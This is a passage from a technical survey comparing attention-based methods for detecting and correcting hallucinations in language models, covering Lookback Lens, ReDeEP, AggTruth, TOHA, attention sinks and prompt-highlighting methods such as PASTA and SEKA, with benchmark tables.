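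The direct evidence for this is a single example. While the model wrote the unsupported phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century", the ratio fell in the heads with the most positive coefficients and rose slightly in those with the most negative ones. This fits the signs of the coefficients, but doesn't show what the negative heads do.

The length effect could produce negative coefficients even if no head has such a role. In a head with fixed shares, the ratio rises as the answer grows. If errors also become more common later in the answer, as Yang and colleagues found for Llama 3.1, a high ratio in that head would correlate with errors, and the regression would give it a negative coefficient. The regression may also give some heads negative coefficients to offset others, since many of the 1,024 ratios probably overlap in what they measure. Comparing supported and unsupported windows at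 the same position in their answers would help separate these explanations.

### From the 7B model to the 13B model

A detector trained on one model's heads can't be applied directly to a model with a different number of heads. Llama-2 13B has 1,600 heads, with no known mapping to the 1,024 heads of the 7B model. Chuang and colleagues had the 7B model write the responses, ran the 13B model over the same text, and fitted a linear regression that predicts each 7B ratio from all the 13B ratios. The original detector could then use the predicted ratios. This procedure needs no new labels, but both models must process the training examples.

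The table compares this mapped detector with one trained directly on the 13B model's ratios. In the third row, the training and test examples come from separate sets within Natural Questions.

| Trained on → tested on | Spans, 13B detector | Spans, mapped 7B detector | Windows, 13B detector | Windows, mapped 7B detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
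| Summaries → questions | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| Questions → questions | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |

On marked spans, the mapping lowers performance by between 0.06 and 0.13. On windows the drop is less than 0.02, but the 13B detector was already weak there, so its performance had little room to fall.

The two models belong to the same family, and the ratios in other families may be arranged quite differently. Mistral 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, like Llama-2 7B, but Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, found almost no correlation (0.04) between the ratios of heads in the same positions, so matching heads by position would not work.

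In the mapping experiment, the 13B model was reading text that another model had written, even though attention is argued to be most informative in the model that wrote the text. Later work suggests that the method can work when the model only reads the text. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested Lookback Lens on responses from open models, with Qwen3-14B as a stand-in reader. It reached an AUROC of 0.838, and 0.866 when combined with other signals. The data and labels differ from those of the original experiments, so the figure doesn't mean that the method has improved from 0.66, but it does show that the lookback ratio is still competitive in newer models.

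### Choosing between eight continuations

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to steer the model as it writes. Their method, Lookback Lens Guided Decoding, works as follows:

1. The model samples eight possible continuations of eight tokens each.
2. For each continuation, the method averages the lookback ratios over the eight steps and computes the probability that the text is supported.
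3. It adds the continuation with the highest probability to the answer and discards the others.
4. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

The method has to compare whole chunks because all the candidates for a single next token share the same attention weights. Even in an eight-token chunk, the first set of ratios is the same for every candidate, and the last token doesn't affect any of the ratios because it is chosen after they are computed.

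For these tests, the detector was trained only on the CNN/DM summaries. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. The methods in the other rows use the same sampling procedure but a different classifier to choose among the candidates. The figures are percentages of correct responses.

| Method | XSum summaries | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
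| Greedy decoding | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Hidden-state classifiers (three layers) | 47.5–48.9 | 73.0–73.9 |
| Entailment model, same training data | 44.1 | 72.5 |
| Entailment model, 731,000 examples | 59.0 | 74.2 |

On XSum, Lookback Lens reduced the number of summaries with unsupported content from 510 in 1,000 to 414, or by 19%. In one case, greedy decoding produced a figure of $100m that wasn't in the article, and Lookback Lens avoided the chunks containing it by giving them low scores. The hidden-state classifiers also chose from eight samples but did slightly worse than greedy decoding, so sampling alone doesn't explain the improvement. On Natural Questions, however, those classifiers improved results almost as much as Lookback Lens did, so less of the improvement there can be attributed to the ratio.

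The XSum result is also the best evidence that the ratio measures more than length. All eight candidates follow the same document and the same partial answer, and they are normally the same length, so any difference in their scores must come from how the model distributes its attention. The detector can help this much with an AUROC of about 0.66 on windows because it compares alternatives at the same point in the same answer and chooses again every eight tokens, so small advantages can add up.

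GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the XSum summaries, so the detector might partly have learned what GPT-4o tends to accept. The Natural Questions scores, which improved by three percentage points, avoid this problem because they depend on matching a reference answer. A summary can also become more faithful by saying less or by copying its source. Chuang and colleagues report no separate measure of how informative the XSum summaries were, but in a test on conversations, the general quality rating stayed at 5.10 out of 10 while the faithfulness rating rose from 6.08 to 6.27.

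The 13B model gained less when it used the detector mapped from the 7B model. It improved by 3.2 percentage points on XSum, and a detector trained on news summaries did not significantly improve results on Natural Questions.

The detector itself takes almost no compute, but guided decoding makes the model generate 64 tokens for every eight it keeps. On the experiment's hardware, a response took 20 to 30 seconds with the 7B model and 40 to 60 seconds with the 13B model. The method also can't help when all eight candidates are wrong. Chuang and colleagues call it a preliminary approach and suggest that intervening on the attention maps could be faster. *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* later did this by training a classifier to identify attention maps likely to cause a hallucination, then redistributing the attention in them.

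## What do later attention-based detectors measure?

Later detectors replace the lookback ratio with other summaries of the attention weights. Some measure how much attention a supplied passage receives, others measure how concentrated each head's attention is, and others measure how closely an answer's tokens connect to the prompt. Their designers choose which tokens to count and how to turn the weights on those tokens into a score.

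Measuring only how much attention the passage receives can miss errors. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked at cases where Llama-2 7B hallucinated even though the prompt contained the correct information. In 77.5% of them, the model had attended most to a relevant part of the text.

### ReDeEP: the passage against stored knowledge

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages and adds them to the prompt. Sun and colleagues studied why a model sometimes contradicts an accurate passage or adds to it. They suspected that attention heads contribute too little from the passage, or that the MLPs, which they call feed-forward networks, add too much stored knowledge. Their detector, ReDeEP, scores these two contributions separately.

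The external context score is for the attention heads. For each head, the method finds the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention from the current token. It averages their final-layer hidden states into one vector, e, and compares this with the current token's final hidden state, x:

external context score = (e · x) / (|e| |x|)

This score is the cosine similarity, which is high when the current token resembles the passage tokens that the head attends to most. The attention weights only select those tokens, so a head that gives the passage 5% of its attention gets the same score as one that gives it 90%, as long as the same passage tokens get the most attention.

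The parametric knowledge score measures how much an MLP changes the model's prediction. The method converts the hidden states before and after the MLP into next-token probabilities and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. Suppose a model is summarising an article about falling revenue, and an MLP changes the probability of "fell" from 0.7 to 0.2 and of "grew" from 0.3 to 0.8. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.19. It would also be 0.19 if the MLP had made the opposite change and corrected the error. The score doesn't show whether the change comes from memory or makes the answer worse.

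ReDeEP combines the two scores for each token and averages the result over the response:

risk = α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)

The first sum covers MLPs whose scores correlate with hallucination, and the second covers copying heads, which tend to raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. Sun and colleagues identify copying heads from the model's weight matrices, then use labelled answers to choose β and the number of heads and MLPs. They used one head and ten MLPs for Llama-2 7B, and three heads and 30 of the 32 MLPs for Llama 3 8B. The second choice fits poorly with the idea that a few late layers add too much stored knowledge.

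A second version works with chunks of text instead of tokens. It pairs each chunk of the answer with the passage chunk that receives the most attention, then compares the two with a separate embedding model.

Sun and colleagues tested both versions on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the hallucinations. It covers question answering, news summaries and descriptions of structured data. The table gives AUROCs. The separate scores come from the token version, and the last column shows the better of two hidden-state probes.

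| Model | MLPs only | Heads only | Both, by token | Both, by chunk | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

In the token version, using the MLPs as well as the heads raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02. But on another dataset, Dolly, the chunk version with Llama 3 8B scored 0.73 with the MLPs alone, 0.62 with the heads alone and 0.74 with both. The results therefore don't show that either cause is generally more important.

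Four of the other baselines in the paper, including perplexity, have the same scores for Llama-2 7B and 13B to four decimal places, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Attending to the right passage and still getting it wrong

In Llama-2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average external context score for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. A low score could mean that a head attended to the wrong text, or that it attended to the right text but the model didn't use it.

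To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues split each passage into spans and found the one with the highest average attention while the model was writing a hallucination. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this span contained information that conflicted with the response. This suggests that the model often loses or overrides information after attending to it. But a span can contain many facts, so the model may have attended to the right span without attending to the relevant fact.

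Sun and colleagues also disrupted parts of the model to see which mattered for truthful responses. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five MLPs by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and MLPs did. The copying heads evidently matter for producing supported text, but such large disruptions don't show that smaller, natural variations in the same components cause hallucinations.

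Their method for correcting errors, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), makes a milder change. It computes ReDeEP's risk score for each token as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the selected MLPs by a number below 1. The multipliers were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly. AARF increases the heads' contributions without changing their attention weights, which makes sense if the heads already attend to the right text.

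Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were more truthful with or without AARF, and they conclude that the method reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". They didn't use GPT-4o to check whether the answers remained complete or well written. AARF also changes the heads and MLPs together, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, keeps ReDeEP's division between passage and stored knowledge but replaces both scores. The new scores come from probes that use a hidden state to estimate how uncertain the model is about the meaning of its answer. Attention still selects the passage tokens. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over ReDeEP.

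### AggTruth: attention to the passage alone

*AggTruth* uses attention to the passage and leaves out the question, the instructions and the answer. It offers four ways to summarise a head's weights on the passage tokens, a₁ to a_C:

- **Sum:** Σ aᵢ, the share of attention on the passage.
- **Entropy:** −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ, which is higher when the attention is more spread out.
- **CosSim:** the average cosine similarity between this head's weights and those of the other heads in its layer.
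- **JS-Div:** the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this head's weights and the layer's average.

For entropy and JS-Div, the method adds one more entry for all the attention outside the passage, so that the weights total 1. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a three-token passage. If the tokens receive 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.85. If one token receives all 0.6, the entropy falls to 0.97, but the sum over the passage is still 0.6.

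The sum most directly tests whether weak attention to a source accompanies errors. For most of the models and datasets in *AggTruth*, average attention to the passage was higher when the passage supported the generated text. But the passage's share of attention also tends to fall as an answer grows, for the reasons given in the previous section. The method therefore also gives the classifier the passage's percentage of all tokens so far. The classifier can use this percentage to correct for length, but also to estimate a statement's position in the answer.

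The experiments used answers to 1,535 questions from Natural Questions and 896 from HotpotQA, along with 1,000 summaries each from CNN/DM and XSum. GPT-4o labelled the hallucinated tokens, and a logistic regression scored windows of eight tokens. One set of classifiers learned from Natural Questions and another from CNN/DM. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2 7B on datasets that the classifiers had not trained on:

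| Trained on → tested on | Lookback Lens, retrained | Hidden state, layer 24 | Sum, all heads | Sum, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → HotpotQA | 0.752 | 0.717 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Questions → XSum | 0.643 | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| Questions → CNN/DM | 0.681 | 0.629 | 0.697 | 0.710 |
| Summaries → XSum | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.706 |
| Summaries → HotpotQA | 0.523 | 0.707 | 0.722 | 0.724 |
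| Summaries → Natural Questions | 0.521 | 0.628 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

The last column slightly overstates how well the method works, because *AggTruth* tried several rules for selecting heads and reports the one that did best across the test sets. Using all the heads lowers the XSum score from 0.670 to 0.582, below both competitors. Selecting heads made almost no difference for the classifiers trained on summaries, so their large lead over Lookback Lens doesn't depend on it.

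The re-test partly contradicts the original results for Lookback Lens. When the detector was trained on questions and tested on CNN/DM, it scored 0.681 in the re-test, close to the 0.661 that Chuang and colleagues had reported. When it was trained on summaries and tested on Natural Questions, they had reported 0.660, but the re-test gave 0.521, or 0.506 with their original classifiers.

One possible explanation is that the re-test used its own prompts. According to *AggTruth*, the lookback ratio counts the whole prompt as context, including the instructions and the question, so its values may shift when the wording changes. The re-test also used newly generated answers and fewer questions (1,535 instead of 2,655), and it didn't vary these factors separately.

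AggTruth's results against hidden-state classifiers are also mixed for the three newer models. These classifiers used hidden states from the last layer and from four and eight layers earlier. When trained on summaries from Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden-state classifier scored 0.860 on HotpotQA and the JS-Div version of AggTruth scored 0.766. On Natural Questions, AggTruth scored higher, 0.853 to 0.768. With Gemma 2 9B, the sum version of AggTruth scored 0.749 on HotpotQA. A classifier on the last layer's hidden states scored only 0.316, so it usually ranked correct text as riskier than errors.

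All the hidden-state classifiers scored above 0.92 in cross-validation on their training data, but their performance on new data was much less predictable.

Vision-language models turn an image into tokens, so a detector can also compute the share of attention that goes to the image. A low share might mean that the model is describing a typical scene instead of the one in the picture. But a high share doesn't show that the model attended to the right object. If the question is about the colour of a car, attention to the sky counts as much as attention to the car. In the comparison by Mann and colleagues, described in the first section, attention predicted errors in vision-language models much less well than a hidden state did.

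### Attention divergence: how concentrated is each head?

A detector that depends on a passage has nothing to measure in a closed-book question. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, avoids this by using each head's attention to all the earlier tokens, whatever they are. The method measures how far the attention is from being evenly spread:

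D = Σ P(j) log(P(j) / (1/T)) = log T − H(P)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attention weights from a uniform distribution is log T − H(P), where P(j) is the attention weight on token j, T is the number of tokens and H(P) is the entropy of the weights. With 100 tokens and natural logarithms, it is 0 if every token receives the same weight, 0.69 if half the tokens share the attention equally, and 4.61 if one token receives all the attention.

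The method averages D over the tokens of the answer, which gives one number per head, or 1,024 for Mistral 7B. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then predicts whether the answer is correct.

The divergence doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention, so a head that puts all its attention on the name in a question has the same divergence as one that puts it all on a comma. The maximum divergence also rises with length, from 4.61 for 100 tokens to 5.30 for 200, so the feature can reflect the length of the prompt and answer.

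van Dijk tested the method on four kinds of question. The AUROCs are averages over repeated samples and five-fold cross-validation within each dataset.

| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (questions with supporting text) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
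| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The TruthfulQA samples had only 272 questions each. On TriviaQA, the Llama and Mistral results match in every reported figure, including accuracy and standard deviations, so one set may be a copying error.

To check for simpler explanations, van Dijk tested features such as answer length. Length had an AUROC of 0.36 on TriviaQA with Llama, which van Dijk treats as a weak reverse correlation. But reversing the score turns 0.36 into 0.64, so shorter answers were noticeably more likely to be right. Attention divergence did much better, at 0.835, but length could still account for part of that result. A classifier that combined the two would show how much attention divergence adds.

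Some of the signal appears before the model answers. In a separate test on TriviaQA, divergence had an AUROC of 0.77 when measured over the prompt alone and 0.87 when measured over the answer. The prompt score may partly reflect how familiar or difficult the question is, much as attention to a name partly reflects how well known the name is.

Van Dijk found that wrong answers had more of the most extreme divergence values, where attention is sharply concentrated, although we might expect a model that doesn't know the answer to spread its attention widely. The classifier therefore has to learn from labelled answers whether concentration in a particular head suggests a right or wrong answer. The information is also spread across many heads. Removing the 50 most influential ones raised the AUROC on TriviaQA slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872.

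### Three ways to summarise the whole attention map

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method that treats tokens as points on a network and sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them. TOHA then finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. An attention head's score is the total length of these links divided by the number of answer tokens.

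Suppose the first of two answer tokens gives 0.6 of its attention to a prompt token, and the second gives 0.7 to the first. The links have lengths of 0.4 and 0.3, which average to a score of 0.35. If the strongest weight from the second token to any earlier token were only 0.1, its link would have a length of 0.9 and the score would rise to 0.65. TOHA assumes that an answer is more likely to be unsupported if its tokens are weakly linked to the prompt. Unlike a simple share of attention, the score lets a token connect to the prompt through an earlier part of the answer.

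TOHA averages the scores of at most ten heads, which it selects using a small set of labelled answers. Many of these heads were copying heads, so Bazarova and colleagues also tried the four strongest copying heads, which requires no hallucination labels. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a text, this lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.89 with Llama-2 7B and from 0.89 to 0.77 with Mistral 7B.

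They also compared TOHA with the lookback ratio, using the same method to select heads for both. On CoQA with Llama-2 7B, TOHA scored 0.90 and the ratio 0.76. However, this isn't a full test of Lookback Lens, which learns a positive or negative coefficient for each of its 1,024 heads instead of averaging a few of them.

LapEigvals, from Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, also treats the attention map as a network. It assumes that hallucinations go with bottlenecks in the flow of information, and looks for these using the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the eigenvalues reduce to a simple difference for each token:

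eigenvalue = average attention the token receives − attention it gives to itself

The average covers the token itself and all later tokens. For example, a token that receives an average weight of 0.20 and gives 0.05 to itself has an eigenvalue of 0.15. Large eigenvalues therefore mark tokens that later tokens keep attending to, such as attention sinks. The method takes up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression on them.

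The list of values doesn't record which token each value belongs to, so the classifier can't directly measure how much attention the name in a question received. It still predicted errors fairly well. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, LapEigvals reached an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.843 for a classifier that used only each token's attention to itself. Across three models and six question sets, it beat the other attention-based classifiers in 14 of 18 comparisons.

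RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) focuses on the attention from each token to the one just before it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) explains that RAUQ selects the head in each layer where this attention is strongest on average. In these heads, the attention tends to drop when the model makes an error. RAUQ gives each token a confidence score that combines the token's probability with the previous token's confidence score, using the attention weight between the two tokens. It then averages the negative logarithms of these scores in each layer and takes the highest layer average as the answer's uncertainty.

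RAUQ needs no labels or extra samples. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) tested it on twelve datasets and nine open models, and measured less than 1% extra running time with Llama 3.1 8B. But because RAUQ also uses token probabilities, its success isn't evidence that attention alone can detect errors.

The detectors compare as follows:

| Detector | Tokens that count | Summary | Use of labelled answers |
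|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | The most attended tenth of the passage | Similarity to the answer, plus changes made by MLPs | Select components and tune their weights |
| AggTruth | The passage | Share, spread or agreement between heads | Train a classifier |
| Attention divergence | All earlier tokens | Distance from even attention | Train a classifier |
| TOHA | The prompt and answer | Length of links to the prompt | Select heads (none needed with copying heads) |
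| LapEigvals | The prompt and answer | Attention received minus attention to itself | Train a classifier |
| RAUQ | The previous token | Attention combined with probability | None |

### When two papers test the same method

Bazarova and colleagues retested ReDeEP on RAGTruth and found lower scores than Sun and colleagues had. With Llama-2 7B, they measured an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for the two original versions. With the 13B model, they measured 0.77, compared with 0.82 for both versions. They averaged over five random splits and used 100 examples for validation. Differences in the test data or tuning may therefore explain the gap, but neither paper isolates the cause.

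The scores fell much further on individual parts of RAGTruth. With the 7B model, ReDeEP scored 0.54 on question answering and 0.52 on news summaries, barely better than guessing. This can happen when a dataset mixes tasks with different error rates. Suppose two equally large tasks have error rates of 80% and 20%. A detector that always gives answers in the first task higher risk scores, but guesses within each task, would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the mixture.

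Some of ReDeEP's overall score might therefore come from telling the tasks apart. ReDeEP might also work well on the third task, describing structured data, for which Bazarova and colleagues give no separate result. TOHA's scores also fell, but less sharply, from 0.70 on the whole dataset to 0.65 on questions and 0.56 on news summaries.

The comparisons in van Dijk's paper are harder to interpret because the baseline scores come from other papers. On HotpotQA, van Dijk lists 0.78 for attention divergence with Mistral 7B and 0.71 for TOHA. But the TOHA score comes from Bazarova and colleagues, who used an earlier version of Mistral, so the two scores are based on different answers. TOHA also used about 100 labelled examples to select its attention heads, whereas van Dijk trained a classifier on most of a 2,000-question sample.

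On TruthfulQA, van Dijk's model chose a letter from a list, while the model in the LapEigvals experiments wrote its own answer. Van Dijk also quotes a LapEigvals score of 0.829 for Llama 3.2 3B. In their main results, Binkowski and colleagues report 0.787 for that model and 0.829 for the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

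## Does attention show what an answer relied on, and does changing it correct errors?

A detector such as SAT Probe works as long as weak attention to a name tends to accompany wrong answers, even if the answer didn't depend on that attention and the weak attention didn't cause the error. Testing for reliance or causation takes an intervention. Researchers can test whether an answer relied on a word by changing the attention to that word and seeing whether the answer changes. To test whether weak attention caused an error, they have to raise the attention and see whether the answer becomes right.

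Raising attention to a passage in the prompt makes models follow that passage more often, sometimes much more. There is far less evidence on closed-book questions. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, found no improvement on these questions, but they raised attention to an instruction rather than to the name in the question.

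### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with classifiers much simpler than today's language models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied mainly BiLSTMs, networks that process a text in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and the model classifies the text from that average. Researchers often coloured words by their attention weights and presented the darkest ones as the reason for the prediction.

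Jain and Wallace argued that if attention shows what a prediction relied on, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently. In one film review, which the model correctly classed as negative, "waste" received strong attention. Jain and Wallace constructed another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

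They also deleted each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. In the BiLSTMs, the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was at most 0.47 on any dataset. The attention weights agreed much better with a second, gradient-based measure of importance in a model that processed each word separately (0.50 to 0.79) than in the BiLSTMs (−0.02 to 0.49). This is probably because a BiLSTM's hidden state at "was" already contains information about "waste". Language models also mix information between tokens, so a model can attend weakly to a name and still use it by attending to a later token that contains information about the name.

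Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument based on alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Even if two sets of weights give the same prediction, the original may still be one valid explanation among several.

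Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that attention made little difference on some of the datasets. On a set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights could hardly have lowered it much. On hospital records of diabetes, equal weighting lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then transferred the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the transferred weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from an adversarial model, which was trained to predict like the original while attending differently. The original weights scored higher than the adversarial ones on three of four datasets and tied on the fourth. The original weights seem to contain information about which words matter, even if they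 don't fully explain the prediction.

### The weight and the vector it multiplies

What a transformer's attention head moves from a token depends on the token's transformed value vector as well as its attention weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the product of the two in BERT, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Earlier work had found that BERT attends heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, although it has no content. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vector tends to be short where its weight is large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so its contribution stays small. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to move.

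For tokens other than separators, punctuation and the opening marker, the correlation was −0.06. The lengths of the transformed values typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average. Weights may therefore approximate contributions reasonably well when a detector compares one name with another, but poorly when special tokens are involved. That would fit the small difference between the two versions of SAT Probe on questions with one constraint, though BERT is a very different model from Llama-2.

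The length of a contribution doesn't indicate its direction, so a long contribution might push the model towards "hockey" instead of "basketball". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) accounts for direction by combining the attention weight with how well the value vector aligns with a particular next token.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the original dispute concerned classifiers. Later work on language models has checked attention against the effect of removing part of the prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which learns to predict these effects from the attention weights of individual heads. It matched the quality of earlier methods that needed far more computation. The weights can therefore show what an answer relied on, once a method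 such as AT2 has learned how much each head's attention counts.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to regions of an image, using one feature per head. The method learns from examples that the model answered correctly, so the same combination of heads might work less well on wrong answers, which an error detector has to identify.

### Attention sinks

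In language models, the first token of the prompt usually plays the role that the separator plays in BERT. It is often a meaningless marker that opens every text, yet it sometimes receives 20% to 50% of the attention, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is a good match, and the excess weight can go to the first token because it is always available. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that every later token can attend to the first one, while attention never adds information from other tokens to the first token's hidden state.

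*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks keep the tokens' hidden states from mixing too much. In models always trained with an opening marker, removing the marker also removed the sink. Models trained without one formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first. A researcher who forgets the marker when recording attention could therefore get quite different weights.

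Sinks can distort both raw shares and ratios. In this invented example, a head divides its attention between the first token, the other 199 tokens of a document and a 20-token answer:

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | 60% | 80% |
| Attention to the rest of the document | 10% | 5% |
| Attention to the answer so far | 30% | 15% |
| Lookback ratio, first token included in the document | 0.19 | 0.36 |
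| Lookback ratio, first token left out | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The head attends half as much to the document's actual content in statement B, but the lookback ratio nearly doubles if the first token counts as part of the document. If it doesn't, the ratio stays the same.

The usual correction is to leave out the first token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes it from the colour scale of its attention maps because its large weight obscures the differences between other tokens. Researchers can also rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, but this loses information. In the example, the document gets 25% of the remaining attention in both statements, even though the head moved half as much from it in statement B. The length of the contribution would show this difference.

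The sink may also be informative. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites one line of work that treats it as a way for a head to do nothing, and a more recent analysis in which it encodes global information that affects the output. Bazarova and colleagues found that the heads TOHA selects often attended strongly to the first token in hallucinated answers, and less so in supported ones. Many of these are copying heads, which attend to the first token when the current text has no earlier match. For such heads, keeping the first token's share of attention as a separate feature would be better than discarding it.

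Model designers can suppress sinks with gated attention, which controls how much information a head passes on. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that this adds parameters and complexity. A detector tuned on a model with strong sinks may also receive quite different attention weights when used on a model without them.

### PASTA: highlighting part of a prompt

Blocking attention to a name lowers the probability of the right answer, so models need some attention to it, but this doesn't show that more attention would correct a wrong answer. Steering a name with an entity direction can raise attention to it, but also changes the name's hidden state. ReDeEP's correction method amplifies the information that attention heads move without changing their attention weights, so neither method tests the effect of more attention alone.

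Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, changed the weights directly. Their method, PASTA, lets a user highlight part of a prompt. In selected heads, it reduces the attention to everything else:

new weight = A / C for highlighted tokens, and αA / C for all others

Here A is the original weight, C rescales the weights so they add up to 1, and α is 0.01. If the highlighted text had 10% of a head's attention, it now has 92%.

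To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, then kept the heads that ranked highly on every task. Steering 50 to 100 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads worked best. Steering all of them did worse than steering none on a test that required answers in JSON, a structured data format.

One task uses CounterFact, the source of some of SAT Probe's closed-book questions, but includes the answer in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain the statement that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player and is currently a baseball player, followed by a question about his profession. PASTA steers attention toward the new statement. LLaMA-7B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 58.5% of cases without steering and 98.8% with it, even when Zhang and colleagues chose which heads to steer using only other tasks.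 In another task, the model had to identify a person's occupation from a biography, and steering attention toward the first sentence raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.5%.

These large effects show that changing attention can change how a model uses text in its prompt. But a model succeeds on CounterFact by repeating the false statement that was highlighted. PASTA would correct an error only if the user highlighted something true.

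Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the same kind of conflict between stored facts and false statements in a prompt, and found that changing attention at certain positions controlled how strongly each influenced the model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found much less specialisation among the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one, and the important heads suppressed the true word. These heads seem to suppress repeated words whether or not they are correct, so strengthening them wouldn't make a model more truthful in general.

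### Newer methods and their side effects

Later methods differ in how strongly they change attention. The last column shows how one typical setting of each method changes the share of attention on text that starts with 10% of a head's attention.

| Method | What it changes | New share |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Multiplies all other weights by 0.01 in selected heads, then rescales | 92% |
| SpotLight | Raises the text's scores in every head when its share is below a target (here 30%) | 25% |
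| InstABoost | Multiplies the text's weights by a constant (here 10) in every head, then rescales | 53% |

SpotLight falls short of its target here because the softmax rescales the weights after the boost. Guardieiro and colleagues compared their own method, InstABoost, with PASTA and SpotLight on Llama 3 8B. When they told the model to answer with a given emotion, its answers expressed that emotion 69% of the time without steering, 82% with PASTA, 88% with InstABoost and 93% with SpotLight.

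A fourth method, SEKA, comes from Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*. It changes the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model computes any attention weights:

new key = k + (g₁P₁k + g₂P₂k) / 2

P₁ and P₂ are matrices that pick out directions in the key, and g₁ and g₂ set the strength. Li and colleagues found the directions by comparing a passage's keys when the question was relevant to it with its keys when the question wasn't. The method avoids storing all the attention weights, so it added 0.03 seconds per prompt in their test, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. They compared the two methods on CounterFact and on an instruction to replace "he" and "she" with "they", with scores out of 100.

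| Model | Task | No steering | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | CounterFact | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | CounterFact | 37.6 | 76.8 | 98.9 |
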